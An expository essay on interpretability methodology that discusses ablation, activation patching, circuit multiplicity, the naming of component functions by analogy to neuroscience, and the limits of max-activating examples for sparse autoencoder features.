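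Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem with zebra finches. Hu and colleagues cite Otchy and colleagues (2015), who found that briefly silencing a song region disrupted singing at once, while permanent lesions caused only a temporary deficit. If the birds can recover their song without the region, silencing it must have done more than remove its contribution. The accepted explanation is that silencing also disrupts downstream circuits that are used to input from the region. Ablating part of a network resembles the brief silencing more than the lesion, because the remaining weights do not adjust to the loss. Hu and colleagues also cite Young and colleagues (2000) on the general problem of inferring a structure's function from the effects of lesions.

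### Activations that the network never produces

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that several common interventions push activations outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. Combining parts of two normal activations can be enough to do this. Suppose the normal activations for some class fill a disk of radius r. Measured from the center, the points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the disk's edge. A patch that takes the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disk, about 1.4r from the center.

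An intervention that produces an unusual activation often does no harm. If the later layers don't respond to the direction in which the activation has moved, the shift doesn't change the output. But an unusual activation can also trigger computations that never occur on normal inputs, and these may happen to give the answer the researcher expected.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, worked out how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component. To copy the direction v from prompt A into prompt B, they replace B's activation with

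B + (v·A − v·B)v

where v has length 1. Suppose the activations have two coordinates. The first is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 on both prompts, but later layers would respond to it if it changed. So A = (1, 0) and B = (−1, 0). Now take the diagonal direction v = (1, 1) ÷ √2. The formula gives (0, 1), and the second coordinate, which was dormant, changes the output. Copying the whole activation from A would give (1, 0) and change nothing. The patch succeeds because it uses a difference that the network ignores to wake up a pathway that the network was not using.

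Makelov and colleagues found such directions in GPT-2 with distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that trains a direction until swapping it produces the desired output. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), written by a group that includes developers of DAS, objects to calling these results illusions. Makelov's test removes the part of a direction that later layers ignore, and a large loss of effect counts as a sign of an illusion. Wu and colleagues apply it to a network with three hidden units, of which only the third carries the signal from input to output. When the input changes from 1 to 5, patching the third unit correctly gives 5, but after the removal it gives only 1.8, so the test would wrongly suggest an illusion.

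Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patching along the directions found in its feed-forward layers produced the desired name at most 4.2 percent of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far the patch moved the logits, which can shift even if the answer stays the same. These objections weaken the test and the example, but they do not show that a successful patch must use the network's normal pathway.

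*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) examined that question by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which patches relied on them. When the task was to choose "he" or "she" and the planted pathways involved visibly abnormal neuron activity, they supplied most of the effect in 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes. Measuring how close a patched activation was to normal ones did not reliably expose these cases. On this task, patches that worked through a planted pathway were often closer to normal than other patches.

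The problem seems much rarer in unmodified models. Liu and Chen limited the neurons after the patch to their normal range and checked whether the effect disappeared. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on abnormal activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent did on one grammar task, but only when the researchers barred DAS from the directions it would normally use. Their check can miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual. For now, a direction that an optimizer found by searching for the desired output deserves more distrust than a whole activation copied from another prompt.

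### Causal relevance and causal role

Even an intervention with none of these faults may not reveal what a component does. In a second experiment, Yavuz gave three small models questions that require an intermediate answer, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. He copied the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate one, in this case Simba. This made the intermediate answer more likely than the final one in 28 of 32 combinations of question and model. The result does not establish that the neurons carry the intermediate answer, because copying their activations from an unrelated question also removed most of the final answer's normal margin, with a median of 85 to 92 percent depending on the model. Part of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the right answer, and Yavuz does not claim that the neurons encode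 only the intermediate one.

Hu and colleagues set out five principles for getting from such results to a mechanism:

1. Treat the choice of what to study, whether neurons, features, circuits or whole populations, as a hypothesis.
2. Check whether the network uses the information that a component represents.
3. Distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role.
4. Find out how the components' roles depend on one another.
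5. Look for what stays the same across conditions and networks, and reconsider the original choice of what to study.

They add that every step depends on how researchers measure the system. Under the third principle, researchers should state which operation a component performs and use that to predict where and when an intervention will have an effect, which later quantities will change, and which will not.

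Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, similarly complain that many studies only locate a part that matters. A mechanistic explanation, they argue, should describe a system's parts, what they do and how they are organized. They want researchers to work at several levels, starting with what the system computes and why, then the algorithm it uses, and then how the network's parts implement that algorithm. They point out that neuroscientists had long known where speech circuits are in the brain, but understood them better only after proposing the computational steps involved.

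Researchers had located factual knowledge in the middle layers of a GPT model, but a later study found that these locations did not identify the best place to edit a fact. Makelov and colleagues suggest that an edit can work even in a layer where the fact was never stored, because a simple edit to a layer's weights is roughly equivalent to patching one direction and can activate a dormant pathway. If so, successful editing is weak evidence that a layer's role is to store facts.

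### Different circuits can pass the same tests

A circuit is a set of components and connections that reproduces some behavior of the full network. A task may have many circuits, although researchers often speak of "the" circuit for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough for them to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each had 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates.

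They also started from algorithms and looked for them in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", among other ways. To test a proposed algorithm, they swapped the activations that supposedly represent its intermediate values and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. For just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 mappings onto the network that passed this test perfectly, including mappings for each algorithm. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network, though it fell when they trained the network on several tasks at once.

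Exhaustive searches like this are impossible in a large language model, but Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, he found two subsets with no neurons in common, either of which changed it on its own. Such pairs were more common when the model was unsure, appearing in 13 of 15 cases with a small initial margin and 4 of 13 with a larger one.

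However, different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of copying a sequence of tokens. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits contained different connections, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common tokens and vice versa. A core of connections shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99 percent of their performance in all but the smallest model. When the researchers trained small networks to follow two different rules, the same tests did detect a difference, which makes it unlikely that the tests were too insensitive.

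Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found much more serious disagreement about GPT-2 small's circuit for the task with Mary and John. He varied seven choices, including the search method, the type of ablation and the measure of success, using only settings from published work. He then turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and which layers contributed most. Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a statement, two chosen at random disagreed 73 percent of the time. The most common statement described a large circuit in the early layers, and the next most common described a small one in the late layers.

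The measure of success mattered most, but holding it constant reduced the disagreement only to 59 percent. Some of the remaining disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and asked only which layers they relied on, the statements still differed 27 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for random circuits. Mahale's circuits also behaved differently from one another, unlike those that Makou and colleagues compared. One plausible reason is that Makou and colleagues changed the inputs but kept the same search method, while Mahale also changed the measure of success. His results cover only one model and one task.

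### Interventions that separate the rivals

One response is to design better interventions. Hu and colleagues describe how this worked in a study of mice preparing to move. Neurons on both sides of the motor cortex are active during the delay before the movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone, both might maintain it redundantly, or each might depend on the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Together, these results suggested that either side can maintain the activity and restore it in the other. The researchers would not have learned this by silencing one side and watching only the mouse's behavior.

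*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general point that adding a new kind of intervention can rule out explanations that fitted all the earlier results perfectly, but can never add to them. The new intervention helps only if the remaining explanations predict different results. For Yavuz's 12 neurons in the questions about capitals, four simple explanations make these predictions for the margin:

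| What the neurons do | Set them to zero | Copy values from another question | Set them and any other carriers to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the answer alone | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Carry the answer along with other neurons | Little change | Little change | Falls |
| Supply a constant that later layers need | Falls | Little change | Falls |
| Nothing relevant | Little change | Little change | Little change |

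Yavuz observed a fall in the first test and no change in the second, which fits only the third explanation. Machery's proposal to compare likelihoods without priors is useful here. Suppose that setting the neurons to zero would reduce the margin with probability 0.9 whether they carry the answer or supply a constant. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the 27 percent fall favors neither explanation. Suppose also that copying values from another question would leave the margin unchanged with probability 0.95 if the neurons supply a constant, but only 0.1 if they carry the answer. Observing no change then favors the constant by 9.5 to 1. Researchers can make this calculation before running any experiment, then choose the experiment that best separates the explanations they take seriously.

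Such a calculation often relies on guessed numbers, and it omits the true explanation if nobody has thought of it. Inference to the best explanation has the same weakness, as the dispute over pain and the dACC showed, but the weakness is easier to correct when studying a network. A researcher can use the best explanation so far to predict an intermediate quantity that nobody has measured, then test the prediction on the same network that day.

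Neither method can distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions for every available test. The 159 mappings in the XOR network had already passed tests of their intermediate values. Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and *Dead Salmons* gives an example in which the two simplest explanations are mirror images of each other.

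Méloux and colleagues are unsure whether explanations need to be unique. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but predict the same results. On this view, part of the dispute between Makelov's group and Wu's comes from different goals. A direction that reliably changes a network's answer is useful for controlling it, whichever pathway the direction works through. To claim that the network uses that direction to reach its answer, researchers also have to rule out that the direction works through the dormant pathway.

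## Does an intervention settle what a component's function should be called?

After researchers have ruled out self-repair, misleading replacement values and dormant pathways, and know that a component contributes to a behavior, they still have to say what it contributes. They usually name it after the task they were studying, which can mislead. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026), removing the attention heads with the largest effect on translation lowered translation quality in all eight target languages, by roughly twice as much as removing random heads. It also made the models worse at judging whether sentences are acceptable and at answering multiple-choice questions. These tests involve only one language, so "translation heads" may be too narrow a name.

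Neuroscientists have had similar trouble naming brain regions, and some think poor names are the reason reverse inference works so badly.

### Blaming the vocabulary

In 2005 Cathy Price and Karl Friston argued that brain regions look unselective because psychologists describe their functions in the wrong terms. The supposed word-recognition region also responds to pictures, color patches and braille, and they proposed that its function is "sensorimotor integration". Klein recounts that every task that activates the region seems to require such integration. He illustrates the idea with a subroutine that splits a signal into its frequencies. An image program uses the subroutine to find detail to discard, and an audio program uses it to separate channels. The subroutine has many functions if we count these uses, but only one if we describe its mathematical operation.

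Renaming a region's function can raise its selectivity. Suppose 1,000 experiments include 100 each on reading, naming pictures and braille, and a region is active in 60 percent of each of these kinds and 5 percent of the remaining 700. If researchers name the region's function "reading", the region is also active in 155 of the other 900 experiments, and the likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.172, or about 3.5. If they choose a name that covers all three tasks, the same scans give a ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.05 = 12.

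Klein objects that such names easily become too broad. Nearly all of the cortex does sensorimotor integration at some level of description, so the name doesn't explain why reading activates this region and not another. It is also hard to think of a psychological theory that the activation could contradict. In Bayesian terms, the prior is close to 1 before anyone looks at the scan.

Others want the vocabulary to be more careful as well as more abstract. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, call for a formal cognitive ontology, an explicit list of mental processes and the relations between them. They found more than 1,800 papers whose title or abstract used the phrase "working memory task". The phrase assumes that the task isolates a single process, but often it doesn't. *How to build a cognitive ontology* points out that researchers use one card-sorting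 task to measure both working memory and the ability to switch between tasks.

On the opposing view, a region's function varies with context, so no single name will describe a function that the region performs selectively. The entry on cognitive ontology in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science associates this view with Michael Anderson and others, who suggest that the best description of a region's function may depend on what is happening elsewhere in the brain. Klein, who holds a similar view, agrees that psychologists should rethink their categories but sees no reason to give up specific descriptions that hold only in some contexts.

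If the vocabulary is wrong, that is a problem for forward inference too. In a 2025 talk at UC Irvine, *Inference in Neuroimaging and the Problem of Cognitive Ontology*, the philosopher Adina Roskies argued that critics have been too hard on reverse inference and that forward inference is more problematic than they recognize. Klein had also doubted that forward inference is sound, asking what could justify naming a region after word recognition when it does so many other things. Forward inference also assumes that an experimenter can add one process to a task without changing the others, which Poldrack and Yarkoni think is often false. For example, asking people to press a button when a picture appears almost certainly changes how they attend to it.

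Roskies suggested that artificial neural networks could help with these problems. These networks make it easier to test a name for a component's function, because a researcher can remove the same component during thousands of different tasks.

### What an ablation leaves to the experimenter

An ablation shows that a score on a set of prompts changed. The experimenter chose the prompts, the score and the name for the ability that the score is supposed to measure. Ablation therefore has the same weakness as forward inference, because interpreting the result requires knowing what the task involves. For instance, the stories used in the theory-of-mind localizer may not have isolated theory of mind.

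Names based on a single task have already needed revision. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the task with Mary and John to one in which GPT-2 Medium reads a list of colored objects and has to give the color of one. Of the 32 most important heads for each task, 25 were the same. Heads that copied names in the first task copied colors in the second, so the paper leaves "name" out of the label and calls them "mover heads". Such overlap is not inevitable, since the name task had essentially none with the task of completing a year.

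McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, went further and tested a name on ordinary text. Earlier studies of narrow tasks had found heads that lower the score of the right answer, and had named them "negative name movers" or "anti-induction heads". McDougall and colleagues studied one such head in GPT-2 Small. When the model reads "All's fair in love and", its earlier layers predict "love" again. The head finds "love" in the text and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. To see how much of the head's behavior this operation explains, they removed everything else the head does and calculated:

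share explained = 1 − (change in predictions with only copy suppression left ÷ change with the head's output replaced by its average)

The result was 76.9 percent. So the label "copy suppression" is broad enough to cover both names and ordinary words, but specific enough that the researchers could measure what it leaves out. "Moves information between tokens" would be true of every attention head, so it would rule nothing out, which is the problem Klein raised.

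A head can also perform the same operation in different contexts but contribute differently to each, as Klein's pistons do. In the name task, "inhibition heads" signal to the mover heads which name to ignore. Merullo and colleagues found that the same heads were active in the color task but spread their signal over all the colors, which slightly worsened the answer. Making four heads behave more as they did in the name task raised accuracy on the color task from 49.6 to 93.7 percent. The name "inhibition" therefore fits what these heads do in both tasks, but it would be wrong to infer from the name that they help with both.

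### One head with three possible names

Imagine a head whose removal lowers accuracy both on the sentences with Mary and John and on continuing "1 2 3" with "4". At least three descriptions fit:

- It is a name mover that also has a separate job in number sequences.
- It is a copier. It brings the last number to the end of the text, where a later layer adds one.
- It is a position tracker. It indicates where in the text the relevant item is, and later components fetch the item.

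The second description is realistic. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) found a head in GPT-2 Small that attends mainly to the most recent member of a sequence, and a later feed-forward layer that seems to compute the next one. Removing the head reduced performance by 35 percent on numerals, 28 percent on number words and 43 percent on months.

More tests on names and numbers would not separate the three descriptions, because all of them predict a fall in accuracy. A researcher could instead use activation patching, with two prompts that put the same people in a different order:

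1. The first prompt is "John has the cup, Mary has the key, Ann has the hat. The cup belongs to". The answer, "John", is the first person in the list.
2. The second is "Mary has the key, John has the cup, Ann has the hat. The hat belongs to". The answer is "Ann", the third person.

She copies the head's output at the last word of the first prompt into the second. If the head carries the name, the answer should shift toward "John". If it carries the position, the answer should shift toward "Mary", who comes first in the second prompt. She then repeats the experiment with prompts that contain sentences such as "The cup is John's" and end by asking what someone owns, so that the answer is an object.

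| Description | Remove the head (names or numbers) | Patch it when the answer is a name | Patch it when the answer is an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover with a second job | Accuracy falls | Shift toward "John" | No change |
| Copier | Accuracy falls | Shift toward "John" | Shift toward "cup" |
| Position tracker | Accuracy falls | Shift toward "Mary" | Shift toward "key" |

These tests separate the three descriptions but don't rule out others. A shift toward "John" would also occur if the head carried the word "cup", which the first prompt asked about, since John has the cup in the second prompt as well. To test this fourth description, she would have to give the cup to someone other than John, Mary or Ann.

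Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, made this kind of distinction using prompts about four people. In the original prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activations at the last token of the other prompt into the model's run on the original. If these activations carry a position, the model should answer "jam", because Ann is second in the other prompt and Joe is second in the original. If they carry the person in the question, it should answer "ale". If they point directly to the answer, it should answer "pie".

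Earlier studies mostly favored the positional explanation, and their best evidence came from lists of two or three groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested lists of 20 groups. In Gemma 2 2B, position alone explained the answers near the beginning and end of the list but only about 20 percent of those in the middle. A model that combined all three explanations reached 95 percent agreement with the language models' predictions. "Positional" therefore described the short-list results reasonably well, but not how the models retrieve information in general.

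Changing the input is sometimes enough to choose between names. Lan and colleagues studied two heads in GPT-2 that both seemed to detect members of a sequence. They gave the model months in the correct order mixed with numbers in random order. One head still linked numbers to numbers, while the other linked only the months, so the second head appears to detect items that are in sequence, not just items of the same type. *Talking Heads* (2024) also tests rival names for a head, and rules out "mover" before proposing that the head signals which parts of the context are relevant.

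### Are there fixed units to name?

Unlike attention heads, features from a sparse autoencoder are not part of a network's design, and their boundaries depend partly on how researchers train the autoencoder. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether these features are canonical, by which they mean unique, complete and impossible to divide further.

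Researchers trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768, and adding such features to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. But the features of larger dictionaries were often combinations. A second autoencoder, trained on the feature directions themselves, split an "Einstein" feature into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

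The training penalty on activity encourages such combinations. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with one feature for each color and each shape needs six entries, and two of them are active for a blue square. A dictionary with a feature for every combination needs nine entries, but only one is active. Training therefore favors the second dictionary if there is room for it, even if the network handles color and shape separately. A researcher with the first dictionary can remove "blue", and one with the second can remove "blue square". Both may observe the effect they expect, so neither result shows which division the network uses.

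Features also vary between dictionaries of the same size. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting point. About 52 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, while about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. Much longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8 percent.

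Together, the unstable features occupied much the same subspace in each run, meaning the set of directions that can be made by combining them, so they were not pure noise. Similarly, north and east describe the same plane as northeast and southeast. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data, though this does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. The instability also matters less than one might think from the percentages, because removing stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

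The choice of axes can even determine whether a network seems to have separate parts for separate tasks. Suppose task P needs a signal p, task Q needs a signal q, and two neurons carry both:

neuron 1 = (p + q) ÷ √2
neuron 2 = (p − q) ÷ √2

Later layers recover p by adding the two neurons' activations and dividing by √2. If a researcher sets neuron 1 to zero, this calculation gives (p − q) ÷ 2 instead of p. The recovered value of q becomes (q − p) ÷ 2, so the ablation harms both tasks. If the researcher instead removes the direction in which both neurons increase together, p disappears and q is unchanged.

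Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found this pattern in a network trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks. For one pair of tasks, they looked for two sets of neurons, one whose removal would harm only the first task and one whose removal would harm only the second, and scored the separation. The score was 0.00 when they assigned neurons by their activity and 0.08 when they searched for a better assignment. It rose to 0.37 when they used rotated axes instead of single neurons, and to 0.47 when the axes didn't have to be at right angles. A similar network with a different activation function scored 0.59 with single neurons alone.

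A flexible search might create a separation that means little. Saha and colleagues guarded against this by testing the ablations on new data, but they had told the search which two tasks to separate. Their result therefore shows that the network can lose one task and keep the other, but not that these tasks are the natural way to divide what the network does. Their evidence for separate parts in image and language models is weaker, because they compared which inputs had similar activations and did not ablate anything in those models.

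Because there is no unique dictionary, Leask and colleagues recommend that researchers try several sizes and use the one that best suits their purpose. The encyclopedia entry describes a similar position in psychology, called pluralism, and notes that biology already accepts several overlapping classifications of the same things. Accepting several descriptions is reasonable as long as they predict the same results or serve different purposes. For example, someone who wants a model to stop mentioning blue squares but still mention blue circles has good reason to use the larger dictionary, while the smaller one is enough for removing the color altogether. But "copier" and "position tracker" are not equally good names for a head if patching moves the answer to "Mary".

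## What do the inputs that most excite a feature tell us about it?

Most features get a name before anyone has ablated, patched or steered them. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network and its sparse autoencoder on a large collection of text, and record how strongly each feature activates on each token.
2. For each feature, rank the passages by the highest activation they contain.
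3. Read the top 10 or 20, the feature's max-activating examples.
4. Name the theme they have in common.

One pass over the text produces a list of the inputs that most excite each feature in the dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which found the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) drew their examples from each feature's top 20 inputs. For one feature, these included a railway bridge that was a choke point, an underwater tunnel and an aqueduct, which suggested the name "transit infrastructure". They added that such examples only suggest a name and that confirming it takes more work.

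### The missing probabilities

The inputs that most excite a feature give an estimate of P(theme | very high activation). They do not show how often the theme is present when the feature activates at ordinary levels, or how often the feature activates when the theme is present. An invented example shows how much this can matter. A researcher runs a million passages through a network, and one feature activates on 3,000 of them.

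| Passages about | Number in the collection | Number on which the feature fires | Activation when it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train delays | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5 to 10 |
| Postponed matches | 2,000 | 1,200 | 2 to 4 |
| Late payments | 1,000 | 800 | 1 to 3 |
| Anything else | 993,000 | 0 | none |

All of the top 20 passages are about train delays, so the researcher names the feature "train delays". But only a third of the passages on which the feature fires are about train delays, and it fails to fire on three quarters of the passages that are. She would have to read 1,000 entries to reach the first passage about a postponed match.

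A name can also be too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active on pictures of two dogs and a cat, and inactive on a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If researchers check names only against the pictures that activate the neuron, "animal" fits as well as "pet". Only the other three pictures show that "animal" is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring such names, and only five reliably gave a lower score when the researchers made a correct description much too narrow or much too broad. Scoring a name only on highly activating inputs was among the methods that failed.

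### The interpretability illusion

Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, were the first to show clearly that max-activating examples can mislead. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT, an early language model from Google, and read the ten sentences in each dataset that most activated each neuron they studied. Depending on the dataset, neuron 221 seemed to respond to song titles, to historical events with dates, or to small physical actions. A researcher who used only one dataset would have found a convincing pattern and had no reason to suspect the others. Neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the datasets.

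Readers in the study found a pattern in the top sentences for 80 percent of neurons. In the two controls, they found one for 82 percent of randomly chosen directions in BERT's activation space and in 14 percent of sets of randomly chosen sentences. A pattern is therefore some evidence that a direction sorts sentences by meaning, with a likelihood ratio of about 5.7 (80 ÷ 14) compared with chance. But it is no evidence that a neuron is a more natural unit than a random direction, because that ratio is about 1 (80 ÷ 82).

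Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences with similar meanings tend to be close together, and each dataset covers only a small part of the space. The sentences farthest in any direction within one dataset are therefore likely to be neighbors and share a theme. In another dataset, the farthest sentences lie elsewhere and share a different theme. Judging by the 14 percent for random sets, some of the patterns were also mistakes by the readers. But Bolukbasi and colleagues also found evidence of directions that track one concept across datasets, and they recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

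Features from sparse autoencoders should be less prone to this illusion, because they are inactive on most inputs, whereas a random direction has some value on every sentence. The evidence since then is mixed. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, had a language model describe features in two models, then scored how well the descriptions predicted activations. By automatic measures of similarity, a feature's descriptions changed little across four text collections, but their scores changed a lot. On one common score, the ten best features on one collection of general web text overlapped with the ten best on another less than chance would predict. Features that respond only to specialized text, such as computer code, could explain differences between specialized collections, but are unlikely to explain differences between two collections of general text.

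### Weaker activations and silent features

The researcher with the train-delay feature could have avoided her mistake by reading a random sample of all its activations. The chance that five random passages would all be about trains is only 1 in 243. If weak activations greatly outnumber strong ones, she can divide the activations into bands by strength and sample from each.

To measure what they call specificity, Templeton and colleagues took about 1,000 activations of varying strength for each of four features and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well the text fit the feature's name, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Passages with strong activations fit very well, and the fit got worse as activation fell. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired weakly on similar bridges and other tourist attractions, and the transit feature on instructions about which through-holes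 to use for particular parts.

Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for why a feature activates weakly on text that doesn't fit its name. The model may be less confident that the concept is present, or the text may be about a related idea. The autoencoder could also have separated the features imperfectly, overlapping directions could interfere with each other, or the name could be slightly wrong. This doesn't worry them much, because the strongest activations have the most effect on the model's behavior. That is reasonable for any single token, but many weaker activations can add up. If the train-delay feature activates equally often on trains, matches and payments, with average activations of 7, 3 and 2, trains account for nearly 60 percent of its total activation. The name doesn't cover the rest. Templeton and colleagues also chose the four features because they were easy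 to interpret, so the grades don't show how specific a typical feature is.

Sometimes the theme changes with how strongly the feature activates. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a feature in an image model that responds weakly to green surfaces and line markings, like those on a tennis court, and strongly to a tennis ball. Its strongest examples alone would suggest "tennis ball" and would not show that it also responds to features of the court. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that activates most strongly on text about nuclear weapons, but also activates less strongly on a passage about sending troops to Afghanistan and Iraq.

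Sampling a feature's activations at every level still leaves out the inputs on which it should have fired but did not. Templeton and colleagues found these failures harder to measure, and mainly checked that the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, later found a way to measure them for thousands of features. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new passages that made the feature fire.

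Most features did well, but of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores in a large dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Poorly written passages do not seem to explain these failures. People who did not know which passages had activated the feature rated 79 percent of those that failed to activate it as indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83 percent of those that did activate it.

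The dictionary is probably worse than these numbers suggest. Tian and colleagues excluded about four fifths of the features they sampled because the features fired too rarely or did not fire reliably on shortened versions of their own examples. Larger dictionaries also had lower average sensitivity. One known cause is that a general feature, such as one for mathematics, can fail to fire when a more specific one, such as one for algebra, does.

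### Finding out what drives a feature

The passages that most excite a feature do make it fire, since activations depend entirely on the input and the weights. But it is uncertain which property of the passages was responsible, even after sampling at more levels of activation. Editing the input can settle this, as when Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the dose of Tylenol in a sentence.

Templeton and colleagues tested their "code error" feature on several kinds of input. It fired when they misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt" in a short Python program, and it fired on the same mistake in two other programming languages. It did not fire on "turn rihgt" in a set of walking directions, so it was not a general detector of typing errors. But it did fire when a correctly spelled program divided by zero. Another feature fired on the name of a function that added two numbers but not on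 the same name when the function multiplied them. It also fired when the function called another one that did the adding, so it was probably not just responding to a nearby plus sign.

Near misses, which fit a name in some respects but not in others, are also useful. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes such tests. It starts from a feature's top ten inputs, proposes several names, writes text to test each one, and revises or rejects the names that fail. One feature had the published name "English negative contractions", but it responded only to "can't", not to "won't" or "don't". Another responded to locks in computer code but not to "He turned the lock on the door." Across three language models, texts written from names based on top inputs alone scored an average of 0.30 for activating the feature, while texts written from tested names scored 0.59.

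If a feature's name is too broad, like "animal" for the pet neuron, some texts that fit the name will fail to activate the feature. If the name is too narrow, like "train delays", some near misses will activate it, such as a sentence about a postponed match. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds of text, and accepts a name only if at least 80 percent of the fitting prompts activate the feature and at least 80 percent of the near misses don't.

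Near misses provide causal evidence if the researcher writes them to differ from a fitting text in one known respect. Those found in a collection may differ in other ways too, so the evidence they provide is still correlational.

Researchers can also synthesize inputs to activate a feature instead of searching a collection of text, which may not contain the right examples. In the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, roughly 65 percent of the features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

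De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B to write text for any direction v. During training, the copy earned a reward according to how closely the original model's activations on that text matched v:

reward = the highest value of cos(v, h) over the scored tokens

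Here h is the original model's activation at a token, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. There was also a small penalty for length. The researchers then asked the copy for eight texts for each of 512 features it had not seen in training. For 89 percent of the features, at least one text made the feature fire, and for about 30 percent, the best text activated the feature more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 million tokens.

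They also tested 334 directions they had built from texts about known concepts. A language model read eight texts per direction and tried to pick the right concept out of ten. It succeeded 96 percent of the time with synthesized texts but only 61 percent with the passages from the collection that most activated the direction. This is unusually direct evidence that such passages can point to the wrong concept, although these directions may be harder to identify from top passages than features, which an autoencoder learns from ordinary text.

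Running the original model on a synthesized text is a causal test, but only of the text as a whole. If a story about a delayed train activates the feature, the researcher still has to edit the story to find out whether the train or the delay matters. Synthesized texts can also lead to narrower names. Feature names based on synthesized texts covered only 38 percent of new passages that activated the feature, compared with 71 percent for names based on passages from the collection. De Schamphelaere and colleagues think this is because texts written for one feature vary less than passages from a collection, although choosing the most varied texts did not close the gap.

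### From what drives a feature to what it does

All of these tests measure the feature's own activation, not what happens in later layers. Unit A in the French example could pass every one of them and have no effect on the output. Even when a feature does have an effect, the feature's name may not describe that effect. Liu and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to words about cats and, when amplified, makes words like "cute" and "lovely" more likely. Among features with reliable descriptions of both inputs and effects, the two descriptions differed in meaning 71 percent of the time.

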